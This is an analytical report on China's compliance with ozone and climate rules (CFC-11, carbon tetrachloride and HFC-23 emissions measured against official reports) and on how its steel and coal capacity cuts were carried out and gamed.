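The Environmental Investigation Agency called for more enforcement based on intelligence about the producers. According to UNEP, the Multilateral Fund's executive committee suggested that China hire a non-governmental consultant to study what had led to the illegal production and use. The seizures could not provide the explanation that both wanted. When China closed its legal CFC plants, auditors had a list of them and checked that the equipment was gone. Nobody had such a list for the illegal plants, so a fall in emissions could show that they had stopped but not that they were unable to start again.

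### The fall in emissions

CFC-11 in the atmosphere declined by only 0.3 per cent a year in 2017–2018. By late 2019 and early 2020 it was declining by 1.0 per cent a year, faster than at any time since regular measurements began in the 1970s. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres narrowed from 2.9 parts per trillion in 2014–2017 to 2.1 in 2019. In the autumn of 2019, CFC-11 at Mauna Loa no longer rose and fell with other industrial gases from eastern Asia, although air was still arriving from there.

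Montzka and colleagues corrected for the effects of the winds and estimated that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. A companion study used the stations at Gosan and Hateruma to estimate emissions from eastern China. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021) gives the results of both, in thousand tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
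|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world: to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China's drop of 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes accounts for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global decline. Most of the regional drop came from Shandong and Hebei, the provinces where emissions had risen most. Emissions also seem to have fallen in places the stations could not observe, which might be other parts of China or other countries.

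Undisclosed production was probably already under way in 2008–2012, so a return to that period's emissions level does not mean that the cheating had stopped. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's technical experts estimate that another 15,000 to 40,000 tonnes of CFC-11 were produced or taken from recent stocks in 2019. Montzka and colleagues estimate that emissions that year were 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what old products alone should have released. In Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, Stephen Montzka said it was hard to tell whether emissions were back to where they would have been.

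Some of the damage is also still to come. Most of the illegal CFC-11 went into foam, and Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production had added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the world's bank of CFC-11 by the start of 2020. The estimate for eastern China is 75,000 tonnes (range 46,000 to 112,000). The crackdown could stop manufacturers from making new foam with CFC-11, but it did nothing about the foam panels already in buildings.

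### Did the crackdown cause it?

Montzka and colleagues conclude that the fall probably resulted from stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere after 2017. The pandemic cannot explain it, because emissions had returned to their earlier level before the end of 2019. A worldwide change in demand for foam would not explain why the fall was greatest in the two provinces that journalists and inspectors were concentrating on.

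Illegal production may have started to fall before the crackdown. Carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 can both escape when a plant makes CFC-11, so they may reveal a change in production sooner than CFC-11 itself. Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's CFC-12 emissions dropped suddenly in about 2016. Carbon tetrachloride emissions had risen from 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017, and began to fall in about 2017. Both declines started before the scientists published their discovery in May 2018.

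Local enforcement may already have been working. Officials in Shandong were writing about illegal production in 2016 and 2017, and Beijing tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride in January 2018. Foam makers could have kept using stored CFC-11 for a while after production fell. If so, the Chinese state still deserves credit, but exposure from abroad deserves less.

Another possibility is that the producers moved. Two of the three plants inspectors found were in Henan, which is outside the area Gosan and Hateruma can observe reliably. If production had shifted there from Shandong, the stations would have recorded less carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 while foam factories nearer the coast continued to release CFC-11. Two plants are weak evidence of a migration, but they show that a decline in these gases over eastern China need not mean a decline in Chinese production.

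Production had not ended by May 2018. Minghe was still buying CFC-11 a year later, and the Bo'ai plant had 13 tonnes in stock when inspectors arrived in May 2019. Global CFC-11 emissions in 2018 were about as high as in the previous four years, although eastern China's had already started to fall. The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres began to narrow around mid-2018, at about the time of the first raids and before the national campaign, but natural changes in the winds make that date uncertain.

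The inspections could not have directly removed 10,000 tonnes of annual emissions. Six fined companies and three small plants are too few to account for that much, and the supervisors reached the carbon tetrachloride producers only in June 2019, when emissions had already fallen a long way. If the crackdown caused most of the fall, it did so mainly by deterring firms that inspectors never caught. This is plausible because foam makers had read about the scandal, their suppliers were at risk of arrest, and local officials were closing workshops such as Zhang Wenbo's in Xingfu, whether or not these closures appeared in the national totals. The most likely explanation is that illegal production in eastern China was already shrinking gradually, and the exposure and crackdown made it shrink rapidly. The measurements are not precise enough to show how much of the fall each caused.

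### After 2019

Fear of punishment can fade after a campaign ends, so later measurements matter. EIA's *World's most successful green treaty threatened by a chemical nightmare* reports that CFC-11 emissions kept falling through 2020 and into early 2021. The agency had good reason to publicise any relapse, so its report is more persuasive than a statement from the ministry would be.

*Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates China's emissions of CFC-12, a gas related to CFC-11, from 6,814 measurements at three Chinese stations. It finds that emissions fell by 72 per cent, from 12,700 ± 2,200 tonnes in 2016 to 3,600 ± 800 tonnes in 2024, or about 15 per cent a year.

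The 15 per cent fall in CFC-12 emissions is encouraging, because large-scale CFC-11 production would normally add to them. It does not prove that nobody is making CFC-11, since a skilled operator can make it with very little CFC-12. Much of the fall may also have come from old refrigeration equipment running out of gas. Worldwide CFC-12 emissions fell by 12 per cent a year in 2000–2009, according to Chipperfield and colleagues, so a 15 per cent fall could have happened without a crackdown.

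The measurements show that China can now check some of its emissions using data collected on its own territory. In 2018 nearly all the evidence had come from foreign islands. The ministry started planning a monitoring network in 2019 and intended to begin measurements in 2022. Ma and colleagues could trace only 22.6 per cent of the world's CFC-12 emissions in 2024, all of it to China, because most other countries had no recent estimate of this kind.

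The pressure on foam makers has increased since then. The government's 2025 plan bans the production of HCFC-141b for foam and other controlled uses from 1 January 2026. A shortage of that chemical helped push small factories back to CFC-11 after 2013. Small factories that have not switched to hydrocarbons or another legal substitute must now do so.

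## Carbon tetrachloride and HFC-23 emissions that persisted

China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and HFC-23 have stayed far above what official figures imply, even though both gases come from a few large, registered plants in the same branch of the chemical industry. This suggests that Beijing's inability to watch thousands of foam makers does not fully explain the CFC-11 episode.

### Carbon tetrachloride: mostly leaks, not crime

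Only 16 plants in China generated carbon tetrachloride in 2019, when the ministry sent teams to them. Yet *Persistent emissions of ozone-depleting carbon tetrachloride from China during 2011–2021* (2025) estimates, from air measurements at sites across the country, that China emitted roughly 16,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year. Earlier inventories, which add up the expected emissions from known activities, gave less than 6,000. Weighted by damage to the ozone layer, China's carbon tetrachloride emissions were comparable to the unexpected global emissions of CFC-11 in 2013–2018.

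The gas can reach the air in several ways, and most of them involve no banned product:

- **Illegal CFC-11 production.** Hidden plants lose some of their raw material. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride* (2018) found signs of a new source in Shandong after 2012, which fits this explanation.
- **By-product leakage.** Some of the gas escapes from dichloromethane and chloroform plants before anyone captures or destroys it.
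- **Feedstock leakage.** The treaty allows factories to use carbon tetrachloride as a raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that the process consumes it. Some escapes anyway. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) takes 3.6 per cent as the most likely loss for feedstock chemicals, according to TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026). If that rate holds for carbon tetrachloride, a factory could handle 100,000 tonnes lawfully and lose 3,600.

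Closing the illegal CFC-11 plants therefore dealt with only part of the problem. According to MIT's *Tracing persistent ozone-depleting emissions to their source*, permitted feedstock uses were an increasingly dominant source over the period. Between 4,000 and 15,000 tonnes of emissions a year remain unexplained. National emissions showed no significant downward trend, though the data end in 2021, only two years after the ministry's teams arrived.

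Leaks of chemicals used legally as feedstocks may harm the ozone layer more than the illegal CFC-11 trade did. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) reports a projection that feedstock chemicals worldwide will delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. The estimated delay from the unexpected CFC-11 emissions up to 2019 was 0.4 to 1.3 years. The two figures cover different periods, and the first includes many chemicals and countries.

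Carbon tetrachloride emissions are an imperfect test of compliance, because a country can emit a lot of the gas without breaking the treaty. The treaty does require countries to destroy HFC-23.

### Where HFC-23 comes from and what it costs to burn

HFC-23 (trifluoromethane) does not harm the ozone layer, but over a century a kilogram of it warms the climate as much as 14,700 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Nearly all of it forms by accident in plants making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and the raw material for Teflon. These plants react chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, and two of chloroform's three chlorine atoms give way to fluorine:

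CHCl₃ + 2HF → CHClF₂ + 2HCl

Some molecules react once more and lose the last chlorine atom:

CHClF₂ + HF → CHF₃ + HCl

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), a report by the treaty's scientific panel, puts the amount at 1 to 4 per cent of the HCFC-22 produced. China generated about 19,300 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, or 79 per cent of the reported world total.

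A plant can separate HFC-23 and burn it. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* gives Chinese government figures of $4 million to $7 million for an incinerator and $5 to $9 in running costs per kilogram destroyed. Those running costs equal 30 to 60 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, which makes burning HFC-23 one of the cheapest ways to protect the climate.

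Incineration looks more expensive to the plant's owner. China's 19,300 tonnes average about 840 tonnes for each of the 23 facilities for which it reports emissions. Burning that much would cost $4.2 million to $7.6 million a year, about as much as the incinerator, and would produce nothing the owner could sell.

From 2006 a UN programme, the Clean Development Mechanism, paid Chinese companies billions of dollars for verified destruction of HFC-23. China's government later provided its own subsidy, which started at 4 yuan per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2014, fell to 1 yuan in 2019 and then ended, according to IGSD's *HFC-23 and China Policy Brief* (2024). By the government's conversion factor of 11,700, the subsidy was worth about $7 per kilogram of HFC-23 at first, enough to cover typical running costs, but less than $2 by 2019.

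### The gap between reports and the air

In the two decades before 2015, global HFC-23 emissions calculated from air measurements differed from those expected from reports by an average of only 700 tonnes a year. Developing countries then reported destroying much more of the gas, which should have cut emissions sharply. Emissions rose instead, and by 2018 the gap between measured and expected emissions was about 15,000 tonnes.

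Much of the excess came from eastern China. *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used data from the Gosan station and the same kind of inverse modelling that had located the CFC-11. It estimated that eastern China's HFC-23 emissions rose from 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 in 2019, when China's reported destruction of the gas should have brought emissions close to zero.

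Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, extended the record to 2023 with a slightly different method. They found that the world emitted 14,000 tonnes that year, five times what countries had reported for 2021. The table sets their results for eastern China beside the emissions that Beijing reported for the whole country, in tonnes:

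| Year | Eastern China, from air measurements | All of China, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8,000 | No figure |
| 2020 | 6,000 | 48 |
| 2021 | 4,600 | 1,090 |
| 2022 | 4,900 | 637 |
| 2023 | 5,600 | 902 |

The shrinking subsidy might help explain why emissions rose until 2019, but not why they fell in 2020, when plants received no subsidy. In 2021 the ministry began sending experts to verify the data at every HCFC-22 plant. Measured emissions fell that year, but reported emissions increased more than twentyfold, most likely because the experts counted gas that the earlier figures had left out.

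In its latest assessment, from September 2026, TEAP puts measured global HFC-23 emissions at 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in each of the years 2022 to 2024. Countries reported 1,003 tonnes of by-product emissions for 2024, of which China reported 938. Adding every other known source, from Teflon plants to chip factories, brings the total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes. About 10,000 tonnes remain unexplained, and TEAP questions whether the countries' reports are complete.

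Eastern China accounts for only about 40 per cent of the gap. Most of the rest comes from places outside the stations' range, but the other countries that make HCFC-22 do not seem to generate enough HFC-23 to explain it. According to Montzka and colleagues, countries without a recent regional estimate, such as India and Russia, generated about 7 per cent of the reported HFC-23 in 2023, or some 1,700 tonnes. Regional estimates from elsewhere add up to 6,100 tonnes. Even if the unobserved countries vented everything they reported generating, more than 6,000 tonnes would still be unaccounted for. Some of it may come from the rest of China. IGSD quotes an earlier assessment that northern China produced about a fifth of global emissions in 2021–2022, although that region may overlap with the area that Gosan covers. Under-reported production or an unidentified source could also contribute.

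### China's case

China's government says it has done more than it promised. In September 2026 the vice minister Xu Bijiu said that China had destroyed 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year over the previous five years, according to *La Chine dépasse ses objectifs de réduction des gaz à effet de serre* (2026), published by the state news portal China.org.cn. Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026) reports that China had cut its production of HFCs, the family of gases that includes HFC-23, by over 1.185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from its baseline.

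The second claim is plausible. Under the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol that covers HFCs, China had to freeze production in 2024 at a baseline of 1,853 million tonnes. *China's growing halogenated gas emissions and banks over 1980‒2024* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives China's production quota for that year as 1,448 million tonnes, 22 per cent below the baseline. Three years at that level would save about 1.2 billion tonnes, so Xu's figure is evidently a running total. The achievement is real but not unusual, since almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

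These targets limit the HFCs that companies make for sale and use, but not the HFC-23 that escapes as a by-product. China can therefore do better than they require and still vent large amounts of HFC-23. The separate HFC-23 quota introduced in 2024 doesn't limit these emissions either, because it covers gas that companies sell for uses such as refrigeration and firefighting.

The claim about destruction is harder to judge, because air measurements show how much gas escaped but not how much the plants destroyed. If China generated 19,300 tonnes in 2023 and 5,600 escaped from HCFC-22 plants in the east, the plants could have destroyed at most 13,700, well short of the 17,000 claimed. But the plants may have generated more than they recorded. China makes over two thirds of the world's HCFC-22, or about 780,000 tonnes, so the reported by-product is about 2.5 per cent of output. A rate of 2.9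 per cent, which is well within the normal range, would allow 17,000 tonnes of destruction and 5,600 of emissions in the same year.

A substantial amount of HFC-23 is destroyed. Montzka and colleagues calculate that global emissions are about half what they would be if HCFC-22 plants released all the HFC-23 they produce.

The air measurements contradict the idea that China emitted only 902 tonnes in 2023. Measurements from Guangzhou, inside China, gave a similar estimate for the east in 2021–2022, though with a wide margin of error (6,700 ± 3,100 tonnes). Other industries can't easily account for the difference. TEAP's highest estimate for all the other known sources in the world is 2,500 tonnes. Even if eastern China had emitted all of that as well as the 902 tonnes, about 2,200 of the 5,600 tonnes would remain unexplained.

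### How a plant can report too little without lying

China's method of accounting for HFC-23 emissions is prone to large errors. The ministry's experts estimate how much HFC-23 a plant generated, subtract what it destroyed, sold, converted or stored, and treat the remainder as emissions. Because the remainder is small compared with the amounts generated and subtracted, a small percentage error in either can cause a large percentage error in emissions. An error of 5 per cent in the 19,300 tonnes generated would be 965 tonnes, more than China's total reported emissions.

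Some plants did not take daily samples because the gas at the sampling point contains dangerous hydrofluoric acid, so experts had to use the amount of chloroform consumed to estimate how much HFC-23 these plants had produced. A technical standard that took effect in March 2026 sets out both methods and should make the figures more consistent, but emissions are still calculated as the difference between two estimates.

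TEAP describes other ways an operator anywhere could miss HFC-23 emissions. An operator who tests the main vent four times a year might find nothing because the incinerator happened to be running each time. The hydrochloric acid that plants sell also contains dissolved HFC-23, which escapes later somewhere else. At an assumed concentration of 0.02 per cent, the acid could release about 700 tonnes of HFC-23 a year worldwide.

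### "To the extent practicable"

The Kigali Amendment requires each country to ensure that HFC-23 from every relevant plant is "destroyed to the extent practicable using technology approved by the Parties", but it sets no percentage. Megumi Seki, who heads the treaty's secretariat, told Inside Climate News that if a country reports some destruction at each facility, the secretariat assumes that it has done what is practicable. Under that interpretation, almost any amount of reported destruction at each facility would meet the requirement. Avipsa Mahapatra of the Environmental Investigation Agency argues that "practicable" means technically feasible, and incinerators can destroy 99.9 per cent of the gas.

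A more useful benchmark comes from the Multilateral Fund's projects, where the duty counts as met if HFC-23 emissions are no more than 0.1 per cent of HCFC-22 output. China's reported emissions are close to that, at roughly 0.12 per cent. If all the HFC-23 measured over eastern China came from HCFC-22 plants, the figure would be about 0.7 per cent.

By that standard China is probably in breach, but the measurements cannot prove it. The duty applies to each plant, whereas the stations measure emissions from a whole region, and some of the gas may come from Teflon production or other sources the rule does not cover. The treaty also requires countries to report emissions from the same plants, including leaks and vents, and this duty is not limited to what is "practicable". If the excess comes from those plants, China's reports are wrong, whether or not anyone intended to mislead.

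Any deliberate venting of HFC-23 would more clearly violate China's own rules. In a notice that took effect in September 2021, the environment ministry banned direct release of the gas and told plants to stop production if they could neither burn nor store it. The notice set no specific penalty.

### Why two dozen plants were not few enough

The small number of plants did make supervision easier. The ministry can send experts to every HCFC-22 plant each year, which it could never do with foam workshops. In February 2026 it held a single training course in Shandong for local officials and for managers and technicians from all the companies concerned, and just over 120 people took part.

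HFC-23 emissions fell by only 30 per cent between 2019 and 2023, and rose slightly at the end of that period, whereas CFC-11 emissions from eastern China fell by about two thirds within two years of the scandal. Compliance is also harder to check for HFC-23. A sample from a foam maker's tanks was enough to prove illegal use of CFC-11, but an HCFC-22 plant produces HFC-23 legally, and its compliance depends on how much it burns throughout the year, which the plant itself measures.

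Large companies may also be better able to resist. The ministry published a draft of its accounting standard in January 2024 but did not issue the final version until December 2025. Hu Jianxin, the Peking University scientist who had doubted the scale of CFC-11 use, contributed to the draft. He told Inside Climate News that he was unsure what was delaying the final version, but that "the companies still complain". He also said that the ministry cared a great deal about HFC-23, so the delay does not necessarily mean that the ministry was indifferent.

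Dispersed sources could still turn out to matter. Hu suspects that leaks from many minor chemical processes add up to a significant amount, and Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency has suggested there may be illegal HCFC-22 plants, which would have no reason to burn their waste. TEAP has found no known source big enough to account for the gap, but if there is an unknown one, inspectors would have to find it, as they had to with CFC-11.

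Measurements at the fence of each known plant could help settle the question, but the treaty's members have not required them. At talks in 2024, the United States and Canada asked countries with large discrepancies to act on them, and China replied that more research and technical capacity were needed. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the members encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked the scientists for further analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

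## Steel and coal capacity cuts

A steelworks or a coal-fired power station is much easier to find than a drum of CFC-11. In 2016 Beijing made cutting surplus steel and coal capacity a national priority, and provinces reported meeting their first steel target early. But most of the steel capacity they closed that year was already idle, and by 2020 national steel output was a third higher than in 2015. Some of these failures happened because companies and local governments disobeyed Beijing, and others because Beijing changed its own policy.

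### How a capacity cut works

Capacity is the amount a plant could make in a year, so closing a plant lowers output only if it was running or would have restarted. A capacity cut has five steps, each of which someone can game:

1. The State Council sets a total. In February 2016 it called for steel capacity to fall by 100 to 150 million tonnes over five years, according to Shine's *Capacity of steel output be cut over 5 years*. The Economic Times gives China's capacity at the time as 1.2 billion tonnes and its output in 2015 as 803.8 million. That left almost 400 million tonnes unused, so on paper the country could meet the target without making any less steel.
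2. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, divides the total. It allocated cuts to 30 provinces and all the large state-owned steel companies, with 45 million tonnes due in 2016, according to Kallanish's *China NDRC confirms capacity reduction target* (2016). Equal shares are easy to defend but ignore where the surplus is. The Chinese government's *2018年钢铁化解过剩产能工作要点* (2018), a work plan for that year's steel cuts, told officials not to spread quotas evenly.
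3. Provinces choose the plants. They can protect the mills that pay the most tax and offer up those that have already failed.
4. Inspectors verify the closures. Bai and Butterworth, in *Chinese steelmaking capacity reduced in 2016 not increased*, describe regular visits by the planning and industry ministries and a dedicated central team tracking progress. A mill can still restart after the inspectors leave.
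5. Beijing rewards the results. In its plan for coal, the State Council (2016) made companies primarily responsible for the cuts and local governments responsible for carrying them out, while the centre paid rewards. Provincial officials' performance reviews also began to count steel closures. If a dead mill counts the same as a working one, the cheapest way to earn the credit is to close the dead mill.

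The central government also had to stop companies from replacing the capacity they closed. A steelmaker could build a new furnace only if it retired old capacity in exchange, and in sensitive regions such as the area around Beijing it had to retire at least 1.25 tonnes for every new tonne. Companies could evade this rule by registering a steel project as something else.

The National Development and Reform Commission (2018) described a case in Pingluo county, Ningxia. In August 2017 the county's industry bureau registered a ferroalloy company's project to process manganese-rich slag. The plans also included a converter and a casting machine for making steel billets. The company started building ten days later, without retiring any steel capacity or obtaining environmental, safety and energy approvals. The regional government received a tip-off about the project in April 2018 and began investigating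 the next day. By then the company had spent 199 million yuan but had not yet made any steel.

### What closed in 2016

Beijing announced in November 2016 that it had met the year's steel target, according to Argus' *China intensifies clampdown on steel capacity* (2016). China Daily (2017) put the final cuts for 2016 at over 65 million tonnes of steel capacity and 290 million tonnes of coal capacity. The 2017 targets were 50 million tonnes for steel and 150 million for coal. By late May 2017, the planning agency had counted 42.4 million tonnes of closed steel capacity, according to S&P Global (2017).

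Greenpeace commissioned Custeel, a Chinese steel consultancy, to find out how much of the closed capacity had been operating. Custeel used government and company documents and its own industry surveys. Greenpeace East Asia's *Despite claims of cuts, China sees steel operating capacity increase in 2016* (2017) reports that 73 per cent of the 85 million tonnes closed was already idle. Companies also restarted 54 million tonnes of idle capacity and opened 12 million tonnes of new capacity. Greenpeace concluded that operating capacity had grown by 36.5 million tonnes, twice the United Kingdom's total.

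The figures in Greenpeace's summary imply an increase of 43 million tonnes (54 + 12 − 23), and it is unclear why the published total is lower. Less than three weeks after publication, Greenpeace added a notice that Custeel itself had raised concerns about the study's definitions, data and calculations.

Bai and Butterworth, analysts at the commodity consultancy CRU, reject the conclusion but not the basic pattern. They estimate that companies had shut 60 million tonnes of capacity in late 2015 because they were losing money. Those mills still existed, so reopening them added nothing to China's capacity. The two accounts compare as follows, in millions of tonnes a year:

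| Steel capacity in 2016 | CRU | Greenpeace and Custeel |
|---|---|---|
| Closed under government targets | 67 | 85 |
| Of which already idle | 44 | 62 |
| Of which operating | 23 | 23 |
| Change in total capacity | −60 | −79 (CRU's recalculation) |
| Change in operating capacity | No estimate | +36.5 |

Both sides therefore agree that the campaign closed only about 23 million tonnes of working capacity, or 2 per cent of the national total. They disagree about whether to count idle mills as well.

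CRU is right that capacity fell, and dismantling idle mills has some value because they can readily restart when prices recover, as 54 million tonnes of capacity did. But Greenpeace's measure is closer to the concerns of people outside the industry, which were smog and cheap exports. Steel output rose by 1.2 per cent in 2016 (Feng, *Efforts to cut steel capacity not working*), and three quarters of the restarts were in Shanxi, Hebei and Tianjin, close to the capital.

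### The induction-furnace mills

The official count also missed unrecorded mills that used induction furnaces, which melt scrap metal with an electric current. These furnaces are small and cheap but give operators little control over impurities, and many operators used them to make substandard reinforcing bar for construction. Beijing had classed the furnaces as outdated, so their owners had good reason to stay out of official statistics.

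One of them was Jiangsu Huada, founded in 2010. According to the Chinese government's *Two steel producers punished for violating capacity cut rules* (2016), the company illegally made up to 175,000 tonnes of low-quality steel and sold it for 640 million yuan. After the case became public in July 2016, local authorities demolished its production lines. Inspectors then found 63 substandard producers in ten Jiangsu cities. Their hidden capacity totalled 12.33 million tonnes, equal to more than a quarter of that year's national target for capacity cuts.

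The State Council punished a second company, Hebei Anfeng, at the same time for building ironmaking facilities without permission. The company had a capacity of around 8 million tonnes, much too large to overlook. The Hebei government had neglected its duties and failed to report to the central authorities.

Ma Qiulin, a vice-governor of Jiangsu, received a demerit, and Zhang Jiehui, a vice-governor of Hebei, received a warning. According to the government's account, 111 officials in Jiangsu and 20 in Hebei would also be held accountable. *China warns officials over failure to crack down on steel overcapacity* (Spring and Thomas, 2017) gives a total of 138 people. *2 deputy governors guilty of capacity violations* (Wang, 2016) called these the first and most severe punishments of provincial-level officials for failing to carry out capacity cuts. But a warning and a demerit are the two lightest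 formal penalties for Chinese officials, and neither removes anyone from office.

The campaign then spread across the country. Tan (2017), in *Timeline*, traces how it escalated:

- In December 2016 Jiangsu sent out inspection teams, and Shandong, Sichuan and Hebei followed.
- On 10 January 2017 the head of the national steel association announced that every induction furnace making ordinary steel had to close by 30 June.
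- Three days later the industry ministry banned scrap dealers from selling to the operators.
- On 19 January Beijing told provinces to send it lists of illegal steel and coal companies.
- In February it barred banks from lending to them, and the steel association published a short list of permitted uses for the furnaces, such as casting and some special steels.

Like the later controls on carbon tetrachloride, the ban on scrap sales targeted a raw material. The ban was probably harder to enforce, since scrap comes from many more places. But an induction furnace uses a lot of electricity and produces tonnes of hot metal, so an inspector can recognise one without a laboratory.

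The problem continued after the deadline. In its 2018 work plan, Beijing still told provinces to prevent the furnaces from returning. The Chinese government's *2020年钢铁化解过剩产能工作要点* (2020) repeated the instruction and set a new deadline of 31 December 2020 for companies that were misusing induction furnaces to make stainless and tool steel.

Closing unrecorded mills also makes the official statistics harder to interpret. Reported steel output rose from 804 million tonnes in 2015 to 1,065 million in 2020. Some of this growth probably replaced unrecorded output, because customers of the closed mills had to buy from legal ones.

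The steel capacity figures are also hard to reconcile with output. If China had 1.2 billion tonnes of capacity in 2015 and removed 150 million, it would have had 1.05 billion left, less than it produced in 2020. Either the 2015 figure was too low or companies added capacity, officially or through more productive furnaces.

### Coal mines and the 276-day year

The coal plan called for closing about 500 million tonnes of mining capacity within three to five years and restructuring another 500 million. Beijing also told mines to work 276 days a year instead of 330. At the same daily output, a mine would produce 16 per cent less coal a year. Unlike closing idle pits, the limit affected working mines immediately.

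Coal output fell by more than 10 per cent. China Dialogue attributes the drop mainly to government policy and calculates that production was 222 million tonnes below consumption in the first three quarters of 2016. International prices for steam coal, the kind that power stations burn, doubled that year, and Ifri's *Steam coal market 2016 supply shock* says the Chinese limit played a key role.

A shortage this large is good evidence that many mines obeyed the limit. If they had generally ignored it, supply would not have fallen so far while prices were rising. The higher price also made obeying less painful, because it benefited every mine, although any single mine could have earned more by cheating.

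In September the planning agency said it would keep the limit of 276 working days a year for coal mines, though it might let mines producing power-station coal work more in the peak season and less at other times, according to SteelOrbis' *China's NDRC not to alter 276-day annual operating limit on coal mines*. Caixin's *Mining Restrictions Eased to Prevent Winter Coal Price Surge* (2016) reports that two months later the agency let mines that met safety standards return to 330 days until the heating season ended in March. Premier Li Keqiang said the country had to balance winter heating against pollution, according to Business Recorder's *China reverses coal mining curbs as winter approaches* (2016).

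Mines that worked longer that winter were following instructions. Beijing had found that its capacity policy conflicted with affordable heating, and it chose heating.

### Permits for coal power stations

Until November 2014, every new coal-fired power station needed approval from the central government, which could take years. Beijing then handed approval to the provinces to make the process easier for businesses. *Why Has China Overinvested in Coal Power?* (Ren, Branstetter and colleagues, 2019) uses records of 313 projects approved from June 2013 to March 2016 to compare the 17 months before the change with the 17 months after.

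Approvals of coal power plants roughly tripled. The provinces approved nearly 200 gigawatts in 2015, almost a quarter of China's existing coal power capacity. *Is China doubling down on its coal power bubble?* (Myllyvirta, Shen and Lammi, 2016) counted environmental permits instead and found 210 plants with a total capacity of 169 gigawatts, or four plants a week.

Electricity market rules made companies eager to build coal plants. The government set the price of electricity and gave coal plants in a province roughly equal operating hours. Suppose a province has 99 identical plants running 5,000 hours each. If a company builds one more and demand stays the same, every plant runs 4,950 hours and the province gets no extra electricity. The new plant still earns nearly as much as each plant did before, all of it taken from its competitors.

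Ren and colleagues express the company's decision as an equation. It keeps adding capacity until

CF × (P − c) = F′ + a

where CF is the share of its full potential output that a plant expects to produce, P is the price of electricity, c is the cost of generating it, F′ is the cost of building one more unit of capacity and a is the cost of getting that unit approved. Handing approval to the provinces reduced a. Coal was also getting cheaper, which reduced c, but the change in approval rules had the larger effect in the data.

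Provinces with large coal industries approved the most. After the change, a province approved another 15 megawatts of coal power per month for each extra million tonnes of coal it mined per month. The average province mined about 10 million tonnes a month, so across 30 provinces and 12 months this comes to 54 gigawatts, about a quarter of the capacity approved in 2015. Before the change, local coal production had no significant effect on approvals. Central approval had evidently kept provinces from using power stations to support their mines.

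Beijing soon intervened, ordering 13 provinces in 2016 to stop building coal plants and 15 more to delay them (Feng, *China pulls emergency stop on coal power construction*). It cancelled or suspended up to 90 gigawatts of projects in 2016 and 2017. It could do this because power stations take about two years to build and cannot be hidden. The illegal CFC-11, by contrast, had already gone into walls and refrigerators by the time the authorities reacted.

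However, the National Energy Administration, the central regulator, relaxed its limits on new coal plants in 2019, according to Xie, in *China's energy watchdog under fire over pollution failures*. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2021) describes an unusually harsh report on the agency that central environmental inspectors published in January 2021. The inspectors found that coal power capacity was still growing in 12 provinces and cities where the government was supposed to be controlling air pollution. Between 2013 and 2017 the agency had also given planning approval to 22 coal-mining projects before receiving comments on their environmental assessments, and 11 of those projects still had no assessment.

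The inspectors also criticised the agency over power stations that factories build for their own use. The State Council had banned new ones in the most polluted regions, but the agency had not enforced the ban and had delayed detailed rules since 2018. One aluminium company in Shandong built 17.5 gigawatts of such plants from 2012 onwards.

Permits surged again in the second half of 2022, at a rate previously exceeded only in 2015, according to CREA (2023), a research group that tracks coal projects. In 2023, Jiangsu issued the most permits, followed by Shandong, Shaanxi, Hebei and Hubei (CREA, 2024). Jiangsu and Hubei are not major coal producers, so support for local mines cannot explain all of the second surge.

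Coal plant approvals then fell to 10.3 gigawatts in the first half of 2024, down 80 per cent from a year earlier, according to the Associated Press's *China is backing off coal power plant approvals after a 2022-23 surge*. The government has said it still needs coal plants for peak demand, so the provinces that issued these permits were not necessarily acting against its wishes.

### Steel from 2020 to 2026

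Steel output fell by 9.8 per cent between 2020 and 2025, to 961 million tonnes, according to the Economic Daily's *钢铁行业提质升级步伐加快* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it was 725 million tonnes, 2.9 per cent less than a year earlier.

Government controls may have contributed to the fall in output. China Daily's *Steel sector shifts to high-quality development amid market headwinds* (2026) reports that five departments issued a plan for 2025 and 2026 that called for tighter limits on capacity and output. But demand fell more than output. Chinese steel consumption in 2025 was 20.9 per cent below its 2020 peak, and it fell another 3.8 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Steelmakers' profits fell by 27.4 per cent over the same nine months. With weaker demand at home, companies would have had to cut output or export more even without an order from Beijing.

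The steel association also asks its members to restrain production voluntarily. Their output fell by 3.3 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, to 599 million tonnes, which the association regards as good compliance. Other companies produced about 126 million tonnes, calculated by subtracting the members' output from the national total, and their output fell by only about 1 per cent. Companies outside the association therefore restrained production less, although they may also make different products for different customers.

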